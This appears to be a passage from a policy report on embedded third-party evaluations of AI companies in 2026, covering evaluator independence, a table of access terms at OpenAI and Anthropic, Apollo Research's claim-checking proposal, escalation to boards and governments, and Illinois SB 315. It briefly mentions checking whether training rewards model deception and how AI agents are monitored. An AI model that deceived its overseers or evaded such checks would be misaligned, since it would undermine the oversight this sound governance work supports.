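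*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also criticises the group's members, describing overlapping boards, shared funding from donors in the effective altruism movement, and people who have moved between AI companies and evaluators. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties do not show that any particular report was too lenient, but they suggest that hosting four evaluators may add less independent judgement than hosting four unconnected ones, if all four share funders, friends and assumptions. A company could add someone from outside this circle, such as a university team or a consumer group, though it might have to pay for training.

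### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues organise their advice around seven questions that the two sides should answer before an embedded assessment begins. The 2026 agreements settle most of them only in part.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents, the agents' permissions, and whether models behave as intended | OpenAI gave each evaluator a limited subject |
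| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees | METR comes close at Anthropic, while Transluce has much less at OpenAI |
| How long does it last? | Continuously | Anthropic promised ongoing access, but Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI and Transluce six weeks |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Transluce has a provisional plan for a second assessment |
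| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access |
| What does the public learn? | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions | METR published a detailed report without most of its best evidence, and Apollo Research will publish two reports |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and a government body in the worst cases | Transluce can go to executives and a board committee |

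Evaluators with continuous access may spend years in the same office. They learn the company's systems well and can check whether repairs work, but they may also start to think like its employees. A short visit avoids that risk but may end before the evaluators understand the systems. Where continuous access isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits that last until the evaluators have answered their questions.

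Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This helps with publication because the evaluator can report a result even if the company redacts the supporting details. For example, if a company has publicly claimed that its training does not reward deception, the evaluator can report "confirmed", "disproved" or "could not assess". The company would have to agree on the list of claims in advance, and the evaluators should be able to add some, because a company may prefer to make only claims it knows to be true.

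Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. Being able to escalate serious concerns to someone who can act on them is therefore as important as publication. At OpenAI, Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact person. It can then go to executives and the board's safety committee, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

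A smaller company can do the same, but its board may consist of founders and investors, who share the managers' interest in avoiding publicity. It would do better to appoint an outside arbitrator, who could read the unredacted report and rule on disputed redactions within two weeks. For a hiring tool, the contract could also require the company to tell affected employers about any model that fails, whether or not the public report names those employers.

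In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, if the company has failed to address serious concerns, the evaluator could, as a last resort, send government officials a largely unredacted report. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The developer still picks the auditor, as under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it can no longer avoid an audit by withdrawing its invitation.
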